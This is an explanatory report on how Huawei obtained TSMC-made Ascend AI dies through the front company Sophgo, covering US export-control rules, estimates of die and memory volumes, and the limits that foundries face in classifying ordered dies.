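# How restricted firms obtain advanced AI dies through front companies, and how foundries and regulators can stop them

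## How an advanced chip is ordered, made and controlled

The companies that design the chips used to train and run large AI models rarely manufacture them. Nvidia, for example, pays a foundry to make its processors. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and the leading one is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most capable AI chips to China, including chips made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls.

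A firm that cannot buy from a foundry under its own name can try to have another company place the order. This front company signs the contract, supplies the design, takes delivery and passes the chips on to the restricted firm. The best-documented case concerns Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, whose Ascend AI processors contained silicon that TSMC had made for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Whether a foundry can catch such an order depends on what it knows when the order arrives, so this section first describes how a legitimate order works.

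### From layout file to finished chip

An order starts at a design house, a company that designs chips and orders them from a foundry. Its engineers lay out the circuit with specialised software, most of it American, to produce a layout file, which maps every shape on every layer of the chip. They also pick a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name like "7-nanometre" or "5-nanometre". The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller one generally means that more transistors (the switches that do the computing) fit into the same area.

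The foundry turns the file into a set of masks, which work as stencils, and uses light to print the circuit layer by layer onto wafers, round slices of silicon 300 millimetres across. This takes a few months. Each wafer carries many copies of the circuit, and a saw cuts them into separate pieces called dies. AI processors use some of the largest dies in the industry, so a wafer may hold only about sixty of them, compared with several hundred phone processors.

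At this first handover the foundry has a layout file, a node, a die size and whatever the customer has stated about the chip. It can be certain of the node because it runs the process itself. BIS found in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, that having the complete layout does not establish what the chip can do. Contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design files, and even a foundry that may read them will find it hard to work out performance from them, partly because the layout does not determine such things as the clock speed at which the owner will run the chip and the number of dies that will share a package.

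The name on the contract is also weak evidence of who a chip is for. Design-service firms lawfully order chips for clients, taking the client's circuit through to production and dealing with the foundry themselves, so using an intermediary is not unusual in itself.

A bare die can't be used until it is packaged. A packaging house, or OSAT ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"), mounts the die on a base, wires it up, encloses it and tests the result. Some foundries, including TSMC, also do this work. Packaging largely determines what the finished AI chip is. Most AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor die to feed it data fast enough to keep it busy, and a single package can hold more than one processor die.

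The customer may leave the packaging to the foundry or have the wafers shipped to a contractor of its own choosing. In the second case, the foundry does not see the packaging stage, which helps determine how capable the finished product is. BIS gives the example of a customer who orders a die with slightly fewer transistors than would make a foundry suspicious, then has a packaging house build that die into a product well inside the controlled range.

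The packaging house, by contrast, can count the dies and memory stacks in front of it, but it did not make the die and may know its client only as the firm that sent the wafers. Neither contractor has all the information unless they share what they know. BIS concluded that checks should rest on two technical facts: the node, which the foundry can verify immediately, and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging house can verify by talking to each other.

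Finally, the finished chips go to the design house or its distributor, then to a company that builds servers, and then to a data centre. The foundry normally has no part in these sales. All it knows about the final user is what its customer chose to state at the beginning and what it found out for itself.

### Why US law covers a die made in Taiwan

A die can pass from TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to Sophgo, a Chinese one, without ever entering the United States. US export law still covers it through the foreign direct product rule.

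Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made outside the United States is subject to US export regulations if it is the direct product of certain technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. The second test is also met if only a "major component" of the plant is such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. BIS's official questions and answers, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List*, give the example of an American company that designs a chip at home and has contractors abroad make and assemble it on American equipment. The rule covers the chip both because of the design technology and because of the machines.

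Very little American content is enough to meet these tests. *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei Extends Temporary General License* (2020), on the law firm blog Cleary Trade Watch, notes that a single US-derived item suffices if it is essential to production. Makers of advanced chips can hardly avoid meeting the tests, because every leading-edge production line uses some American tools. BIS's Huawei version of the rule also covers wafers, finished or unfinished, and binds companies of every nationality.

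A foundry needs a licence for a covered chip only when a further condition is met, which may concern the kind of item, the destination, the use or the user. Most chips that TSMC makes are direct products of American technology, and TSMC ships them without a licence. For Huawei, the relevant condition is the user.

### How Huawei lost access to TSMC

The Entity List is BIS's list of parties to whom exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee can list a party if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It adds parties by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. According to BIS's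 *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States in May 2019, and another 46 affiliates that August.

The listing did not yet stop TSMC, because it applied only to goods subject to US regulations, and the direct product rule was then too narrow to catch most dies from a Taiwanese factory. BIS widened the rule in May 2020 and again in August. The May version was aimed at chips that foundries abroad made from designs by Huawei and its listed affiliates, such as its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, according to WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US China Technology Competition Targeting Huawei Again* (2020). Huawei could still buy chips that someone else had designed. The August version closed this gap. Under it, the law firm Baker McKenzie explained, a chip can need a licence even if Huawei contributed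 nothing to it, provided the supplier has "knowledge" that Huawei is involved in the transaction.

Both versions gave foundries a grace period to ship chips already in production, and both periods ended on 14 September 2020, according to WilmerHale and EMSNow's *U.S. Commerce Department Imposes New Restrictions on Huawei*. Since then, a foundry that uses American tools has needed a licence to make anything for Huawei. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, except for items that can support telecom equipment only below the 5G level, which it considers case by case. An advanced AI processor does not qualify for that exception. Cleary Trade Watch had written in May that foundries would have to give up either their American technology or Huawei, and TSMC gave up Huawei. Huawei could still turn to Chinese foundries, but these cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment.

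This rule depends heavily on what a company knows. US export regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and they allow officials to infer it when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. In its answers, BIS applies this definition to suppliers several steps away from Huawei. A wafer maker needs a licence to send wafers to an intermediate manufacturer if it knows that Huawei is a party to the deal for the finished chip. If a supplier knows that some of its goods will end up with Huawei but cannot tell what share, it has to ask its customer. If the customer doesn't answer, the supplier needs a licence for the entire shipment. A company that learns of a violation partway through an order may not continue to sell, store, forward or service the goods involved.

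So a foundry does not trigger this particular rule if it neither knows nor has reason to know that its customer is acting for Huawei. A front company therefore has every reason to hide the connection. When BIS widened the rule in August 2020, it also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates in 21 destinations, because it said Huawei would otherwise try to use them to get around the restrictions.

Listing affiliates one at a time is a weak control because new companies are easy to set up. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend the controls automatically to affiliates of certain listed parties, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a clean search of the Entity List shows only that the customer's own name is not on it. Even if the rule were in force, it would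 do little about a front company that Huawei does not own.

### The controls on AI chips since 2022

While Huawei's listing covers one company and its affiliates, the October 2022 controls in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cover a class of goods. They required a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level, and used their own direct product rule to cover chips from foreign foundries. The original test combined processing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS then learned that some chips just outside the limits were nearly as good for training AI models, and revised the test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the data-exchange criterion and added one for performance density, which relates processing power to the size of the die. Yang and Shah (2023) explain in *U.S.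 Further Tightens Export Controls and Further Restricts China's Access* that buyers could otherwise have combined many smaller chips to match a restricted one. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the 2023 rule also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS groups the embargoed countries, including China, as Country Group D:5. The same package gave foundries warning signs to look for in orders and put 13 Chinese chip-design entities on the Entity List.

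BIS has added to this structure several times. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) introduced controls on HBM, because a processor die is of limited use for AI without it. BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025 because it judged that foundries could not reliably tell from its earlier warning signs whether a die was controlled. That month it also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

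The law last changed on 19 November 2026, with a further rule that BIS (2026) announced as a measure against remote use of American chips through data centres in third countries. The announcement does not mention foundries, but the rule affects them too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule but still applies the direct product rule to AI chips whatever their destination. It also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have US headquarters, and it narrows the ways in which a foundry can show that a die is harmless. The Korean technology journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, wrote that the foundry change is meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced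 chips through paper companies in third countries.

### What a front company has to misstate

All these rules depend on how capable the finished chip will be, who will get it, or both. The Huawei rule depends only on the recipient, so even a modest chip needs a licence if Huawei is the user. The AI chip controls depend on both. They apply to chips above a performance level, based on where the chip is going and where the buyer's parent company is based.

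If a Chinese front company asks TSMC to make an AI die that Huawei designed, a truthful order would need a licence on two grounds: Huawei's role and the chip's performance. Concealing Huawei's role removes only the first, because the front company is also Chinese and would still need a licence for a chip above the performance level. It therefore also has to describe the chip as weaker than it is, or as part of a weaker product. The foundry can stop the order by disproving either the claim about who is behind it, using commercial evidence, or the claim about the chip, using technical evidence.

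When the customer is in a country to which capable chips may go without a licence, the performance claim matters less, and the controls depend almost entirely on who owns the customer and whom it is working for. BIS cited diversion risk when it added the five countries to the licence requirement in November 2026. It had already reported in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. The rule does not quantify these efforts, and most public detail about the foundry route comes from the Sophgo case.

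### The difference from smuggling finished chips

Most reporting on chip diversion covers finished Nvidia processors that reach China through resellers or data-centre companies in other countries, not dies that front companies order from foundries. For example, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that in November 2026 House Democrats were seeking records on a diversion investigation involving Nvidia and the Singapore company Megaspeed. In such cases everyone knows what the product is, because Nvidia publishes the specifications and the boxes have serial numbers. The deception concerns where the chips are going and who will use them.

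A firm that uses a front company at a foundry already owns a chip design and lacks only a factory to make it. It gets dies it could not buy elsewhere, which it can package as its own product, run with its own software and sell under its own brand. Huawei is trying to build a Chinese alternative to Nvidia, so these dies are worth more to it than an equal number of smuggled Nvidia chips. Looser rules on finished chips do not remove this motive, because a licence to buy another company's processor does not help a firm get its own design made. Conditions that BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026, for example, allowed licences for some finished AI chips to go to China, capped at half the volume of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.

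In one respect, the foundry route is easier to block than smuggling. A smuggled processor may change hands several times after Nvidia has sold it, in places where no one is checking. A front company, however, has to bring its design to one of the very few foundries that can make it, then wait months while the wafers are processed. During that time the foundry has the layout, the customer's paperwork and the wafers. After delivery, the foundry can refuse further orders, but it cannot recall dies that the front company has already passed on.

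## Estimating how many dies Huawei obtained and what they were worth

TSMC made wafers for Sophgo, and the dies from them ended up with Huawei. Most published counts are based on one of two reports from 2025. One puts the total at more than two million, the other at 2.9 million. Huawei uses one die in each Ascend 910B AI processor and two in each Ascend 910C.

### Where the numbers come from

The lower number comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It cites unnamed government officials who said that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS added "if true" before drawing conclusions from this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* later changed this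 minimum to a maximum, "as many as two million".

The higher number and the value of the order both come from the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo and that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies. The charts beside these figures come from the firm's own model of the data-centre industry, so the die total is best read as an analyst's estimate.

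The two counts are compatible, since 2.9 million is more than two million, but later repetitions add little support. The House Select Committee on China (2026), for example, told BIS that Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies from roughly $500 million of wafers, but both of its footnotes trace back to SemiAnalysis.

Laboratories that take chips apart have confirmed that the dies exist, but they can't tell from a few samples how many there are. They have settled most of a dispute about which processors contain them. Tom's Hardware argued in 2025 that TSMC had made only the die of the original Ascend 910, that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made those of the 910B and 910C, and that the 910C had a single processor die. That October the analysis firm TechInsights opened a 910C and found a TSMC die in it. TSMC replied that it was the same die TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, according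 to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. Notebookcheck and the research group Epoch AI both describe the 910C as having two dies, which Epoch AI puts at about 665 square millimetres each.

### Working from the order value to the dies

Readers can check the two counts against the $500 million order value. Dividing that value by the price of a wafer gives the number of wafers. The size of the die determines how many fit on each wafer, and the yield is the share that work. Multiplying the number of wafers by the dies per wafer and the yield gives the number of working dies.

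A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

N = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. CSIS gives the area of the Ascend 910B die as 665.61 square millimetres. For a 300-millimetre wafer, the first term is then 106.2 and the second 25.8, which leaves about 80 dies. CSIS also arrived at roughly 80 by fitting rectangles into a circle. The true number is probably slightly lower, because the formula ignores the strips that the saw removes and the unusable rim of the wafer.

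The price is harder to estimate because TSMC does not publish what it charges each customer, so the table below assumes a range. CSIS puts Nvidia's yield, the share of dies free of defects, at about 41.5% when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. TSMC had several more years of practice by the time it filled Sophgo's orders, so its yield was probably higher. A die with a defect may also be usable if the designer can switch off the damaged part. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei ships most of its Ascends with damaged parts switched off, but CSIS's source said that customers had little interest in such chips.

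| Assumed price per wafer | Wafers for $500 million | All dies | Working dies at 40% yield | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 83,300 | 6.7 million | 2.7 million | 4.0 million | 5.3 million |
| $8,000 | 62,500 | 5.0 million | 2.0 million | 3.0 million | 4.0 million |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 4.0 million | 1.6 million | 2.4 million | 3.2 million |
| $12,000 | 41,700 | 3.3 million | 1.3 million | 2.0 million | 2.7 million |
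| $14,000 | 35,700 | 2.9 million | 1.1 million | 1.7 million | 2.3 million |

The results range from 1.1 million to 5.3 million working dies, so this method can't be used to choose between the two published counts. Both are possible under ordinary assumptions. At $10,000 a wafer, for example, two million working dies would require a 50% yield, and 2.9 million would require about 73%.

The calculation can also be run backwards to estimate the price per wafer. If the 2.9 million includes every die on the wafers, defective or not, TSMC made about 36,000 wafers and charged about $13,800 for each, which is the upper limit on the price. If it includes only working dies and the yield was 60%, TSMC made about 60,000 wafers at $8,300 each. The figure seems more likely to include only working dies, because Patel and colleagues convert all 2.9 million into finished processors without subtracting any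 as defective.

### From dies to processors

According to Patel and colleagues, the dies were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. A 910B takes one die and a 910C takes two, so this accounts for exactly 2.9 million dies, assuming none are lost in packaging. CSIS's industry sources said that only about 75% of 910Cs survived that stage. At that rate, two million dies would make about 750,000 910Cs instead of a million, and 2.9 million dies would make about 1.1 million. The total number of chips would be higher if Huawei used some of the dies in 910Bs. Notebookcheck wrote that Huawei had dies for nearly three million chips, but this doesn't account for the second die in each 910C.

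If $500 million bought 2 million to 2.9 million working dies, Huawei paid $170 to $250 for each, or $350 to $500 for the pair in a 910C. Finished processors sell for far more. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT card was priced at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September 2026. That price includes memory and other components, and a shortage had pushed it up. Even so, the amount Huawei paid for the wafers is a poor guide to what the dies were worth to it, because it couldn't legally buy them from TSMC.

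A better measure is the computing power the dies provided. Analysts often express this in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a processor that began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 650,000 910Cs as about 499,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.77 each. At that rate, 750,000 910Cs come to about 575,000. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The TSMC dies would account for about a fifth of the central estimate.

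Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch believes runs on 910Bs and 910Cs, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 750,000 processors could fill seven data centres of that size.

However, the Ascend is less useful in practice than its peak speed suggests. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running a finished model and was unattractive for training new ones. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. CSIS cites Chinese reporting that many Ascends sat underused because few models could run on them.

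### Why the dies needed memory

Huawei still needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn these dies into AI processors. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that the United States can restrict HBM independently of the dies because memory makers produce it separately.

A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, which takes eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks Huawei had, or four per die. Two million dies therefore need eight million stacks, and 2.9 million need 11.6 million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. If 80% went to Huawei, as Epoch AI assumes, it had about 10.4 million. That would have been roughly enough for the dies from TSMC, with few left for any that SMIC made.

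Huawei obtained much of this stock because BIS was slow to restrict HBM. CSIS notes that Bloomberg reported the planned restrictions in August 2024, four months before BIS acted. BIS announced the controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. AI Frontiers values these at more than $1 billion, or over $140 a stack. At that price, the eight stacks in a 910C would have cost at least twice as much as its two processor dies.

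Patel and colleagues also note that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC. They concluded that memory had become the bottleneck in Ascend production.

### Comparison with SMIC and Nvidia

SMIC, or Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, is China's largest foundry and Huawei's main alternative to TSMC. In late 2024 it was producing about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, according to CSIS, and only about 20% of the Ascend dies on each wafer, or about 16, worked fully. Matching two million working dies from TSMC would have taken SMIC 125,000 wafers, or just over six months of its entire 7-nanometre output. Matching 2.9 million would have taken nine months. But SMIC also had to make Huawei's phone chips and serve other customers. If a quarter of its capacity had gone to Ascends, the same dies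 would have taken two to three years.

These periods would halve if the yield were 40%, the figure the Financial Times reported in February 2025. CSIS's sources insisted it was 20%, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted partly working dies.

There is less evidence on how many Ascend dies SMIC made. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. These totals include dies from both foundries and amount to roughly two million dies, so a stock of 2.9 million from TSMC could have supplied every processor in both years, even after packaging losses. This fits SemiAnalysis's earlier statement that TSMC had made the dies for the "vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs. Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports of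 only 200,000 910Bs in 2024.

The TSMC dies were a large addition compared with Nvidia's sales in China. CSIS compares them with the roughly one million H20s, processors weakened to comply with the export controls, that Nvidia reportedly shipped there in 2024. ChinaTalk puts total Chinese purchases of H20s at about 1.5 million, or 224,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than half the peak arithmetic speed of 750,000 910Cs. The H20's fast memory makes it better at running trained models than this comparison suggests. The dies made little difference to Nvidia's lead worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI processors in 2025, while Huawei produced 800,000.

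### What remains of the stock, and what Huawei makes in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, and Notebookcheck reported that they would run out in the summer of 2026. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its remaining foreign dies and memory during 2026. All three are projections made without direct observation of Huawei's stock. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that the 910C had sold out, but strong demand could explain this just as well as a shortage of dies.

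Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026. About 430,000 are 910Cs, which use the last of the stockpiled HBM and some that smugglers brought in during 2025. The rest belong to the new Ascend 950 series, which depends much more on SMIC. Bloomberg's sources had earlier described a plan for up to 1.6 million *dies* in 2026, including dies already in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI's estimate implies nearly twice as many dies, since 1.5 million processors with two dies each need three million.

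Huawei's 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. Defects land on a wafer at random, so a smaller die is less likely to contain one. By the formula above, about 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer. If defects are as common as they were when 20% of the larger dies worked, about 38% of the smaller ones should work. SMIC would then get 54 good dies from a wafer instead of 16, enough for 27 processors instead of eight. The 950 uses a newer SMIC process, so its actual yield may differ.

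Half of Epoch AI's total, 750,000 processors, is a version called the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM. It uses slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity, and Huawei intends it for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of the 950DT, which has faster memory. It assumes that two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC, supply the HBM for 240,000 of these and that smugglers supply it for the rest.

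The Chinese share of that supply is uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. Prices also point to scarcity. According to China Economic Review, Huawei raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months.

Domestic production is also slow. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Epoch AI calculates Huawei's total 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

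### How much the episode mattered

CSIS called the TSMC dies a "strategically significant stockpile". Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. SMIC's constraints at the end of 2024 support this. Its yields were low, its capacity was limited, and any wafers it used for Ascends couldn't be used for phone chips, which were more profitable.

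The same two sources also support the argument that SMIC would soon have filled the gap. CSIS's sources said that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it had devoted all of them to Ascends, which CSIS thought unlikely, it would have made 800,000 working dies a month even at a 20% yield, and matched the whole TSMC supply in about three months. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of 2025, but their figures for that year are inconsistent. In one passage SMIC makes enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, while another implies only 1.175 million processors in total, even with unlimited memory.

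The disagreement is largely about timing, and HBM helps to resolve it. Without TSMC, Huawei could have kept its fixed stock of foreign HBM until SMIC had made enough dies to use it, and would probably have built many of the same processors a year or two later. This suggests that the front company saved Huawei time more than it raised the total number of chips Huawei could make. That time was still valuable, because AI processors become outdated quickly and Chinese developers were short of them in 2024 and 2025.

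Another two million dies would therefore help Huawei less today unless it could find memory for them. They would still have some value, because the 950PR shows that Huawei is willing to sell a processor without HBM, and any die that TSMC makes leaves room on SMIC's lines for something else. 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) reports that the BIS rule of November 2026 is pushing Chinese designers of ordinary phone, car and networking chips to look for factories at home. Some of them will want the same SMIC lines that Huawei needs for its Ascends, so that room may soon shrink.

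## Judging whether an ordered die is a controlled AI chip

A foundry that receives an order like Sophgo's must first work out what kind of chip it would be making. US law defines controlled chips by arithmetic speed, which a foundry cannot measure before the chip exists. Since January 2025, foundries have instead had to start with the manufacturing process and, for many customers, the number of transistors in the finished package, both of which are much harder for a customer to misstate.

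### How the law measures an AI chip

Category 3A090.a covers the most capable AI chips. In the text that BIS reissued with a correction in February 2025, it rests on two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of an AI model's computation. The factor of 2 is there because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300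 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together. Many data sheets also advertise a higher "sparse" speed, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros, but the formula uses the ordinary speed.

The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the total area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies that use non-planar transistors. These transistors rise above the silicon surface as fins or similar shapes, and every leading-edge process uses them.

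A chip falls under 3A090.a in either of two cases:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

The density condition is meant for small, fast chips, but it also decides whether most large ones are controlled. A die of up to about 270 square millimetres meets it at a TPP of 1,600. For larger dies, the TPP needed to meet it rises in proportion to area and reaches 4,800 only at about 811 square millimetres, close to the largest die that a foundry's lithography machines can print in a single exposure.

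A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips that need a licence for China but not for most other places. It includes chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Both categories exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so the customer's stated purpose can decide whether a chip needs a licence. BIS's examples of covered chips include graphics, neural and vision processors, programmable logic and single-purpose chips, so a product's name does not decide whether it is covered.

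### The Ascend 910B under the formulas

With an area of 665.61 square millimetres, the Ascend 910B die meets the density condition at a TPP of about 3,940, or 246 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its actual speed can be estimated from the 910C, which has two such dies and which ChinaTalk rates at 0.77 of an H100. Nvidia's published peak for the H100 is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which puts the 910C at about 760 trillion and each die at about 380 trillion. For one die, then:

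TPP = 380 × 16 = 6,080

Performance density = 6,080 ÷ 665.61 = 9.1

The die exceeds the 3A090.a thresholds for both TPP and performance density. Huawei may run the single die in a 910B more slowly than the pair in a 910C, but the die would have to run at less than two-thirds of their speed to fall outside 3A090.a. Using two dies in a 910C doubles the TPP to about 12,160 but leaves the density unchanged, because the area doubles too.

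The same arithmetic shows how far a front company would have to understate the die's performance. A Chinese customer who admitted the die was for data centres would have to claim a TPP below about 2,130, roughly a third of the estimate, to avoid needing a licence under either category. One who claimed another use would only have to state a figure below 4,800, an understatement of about a fifth. According to the House Select Committee on China, front companies could at that time "simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications and its end user.

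### Why a foundry cannot rely on the formulas

A foundry cannot check the TPP a customer states, even if its contract lets it read the design file, because the layout does not determine the clock speed. A die with 100,000 16-bit multiply-accumulate units has a TPP of 4,800 at 1.5 gigahertz and 3,200 at 1 gigahertz. The customer can state the lower speed on the order and raise it later.

The rule's definition does little to help a foundry judge a new die from an unfamiliar design house. BIS tells exporters to assume the highest processing rate that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. That works for an Nvidia processor, because Nvidia wants buyers to know how fast it is, but the only brochure for the new die comes from the customer the foundry is trying to check.

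Regulators can require testing of finished chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made it possible in January 2026 to export some Nvidia H200-class processors to China, it required independent testing in the United States to verify their specifications. A foundry has to decide whether a die is controlled before there is anything to test, or at best when it has only bare dies.

Even a correct figure for the die can be wrong for the product, because the foundry makes the same die whether the package will hold one or several. A data-centre die of 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,300 has a performance density of about 2.9, so it falls under neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b. Two of these dies in one package have a combined TPP of 4,600 and fall under 3A090.b, and three have 6,900 and fall under 3A090.a.

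### The 2023 red flag

BIS first tried to make foundries less dependent on customers' statements in October 2023, when it gave them a new set of warning signs. One of these, Red Flag 19, concerned any item with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later said that such an item very probably needed a licence, whatever technical parameters the customer had stated. When the flag applied, the foundry had to ask about the end use, end user and destination. If the answers did not settle whether a licence was needed, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

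By January 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also meet the 3A090 limits. The red flag did not help a foundry identify these chips. It also depended on HBM, which a foundry sees only if it does the packaging. The House Select Committee on China treats the Sophgo orders as exports of unpackaged dies, and on such an order TSMC would have had no memory stacks to inspect.

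Red flags are also a weak check on a foundry that wants to keep a customer, because they matter only if someone notices them, and a plausible answer can resolve them. The January 2025 rule changed the default by presuming that an advanced logic die is controlled unless shown otherwise.

### The presumption

Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, BIS requires a foundry or packaging house to presume, before it ships a logic die, that the die is controlled if it was made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. The rule defines the node by a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap.

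The company must presume both that the die falls under 3A090.a and that it is "designed or marketed for datacenters". The second presumption blocks the easier of the two lies described above, because a customer can no longer avoid the control by saying the chip is for something else. Only foundries and packaging houses have to make these presumptions. A distributor or server maker further along the supply chain still classifies the chip by its performance.

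A data sheet from a design house that BIS has approved or authorized overcomes the presumption. Without one, the foundry has needed an attestation that the finished package is below a transistor ceiling. The foundry can attest to this itself if it packages the die outside China and the other embargoed countries. Otherwise, the attestation must come from an approved packaging house. 이 reported that in November 2026 BIS withdrew these transistor routes from designers with ties to China and some other countries, so a firm like Sophgo could not use them today. Unvetted designers elsewhere can still use them, and a front company can set up in one of those places.

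The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, BIS raises it to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later.

The rule is loosely worded in places where a compliance officer needs it to be exact. It gives no figure for 2028, so read literally, the ceiling for a chip without HBM drops back to 30 billion transistors that year. One paragraph also requires foundries to presume that a chip is controlled when its transistor count "is below" the ceiling, the reverse of what the rest of the rule requires. BIS plainly meant "exceeding", the word used in the explanation it published with the rule, but the February 2025 correction repeated the error.

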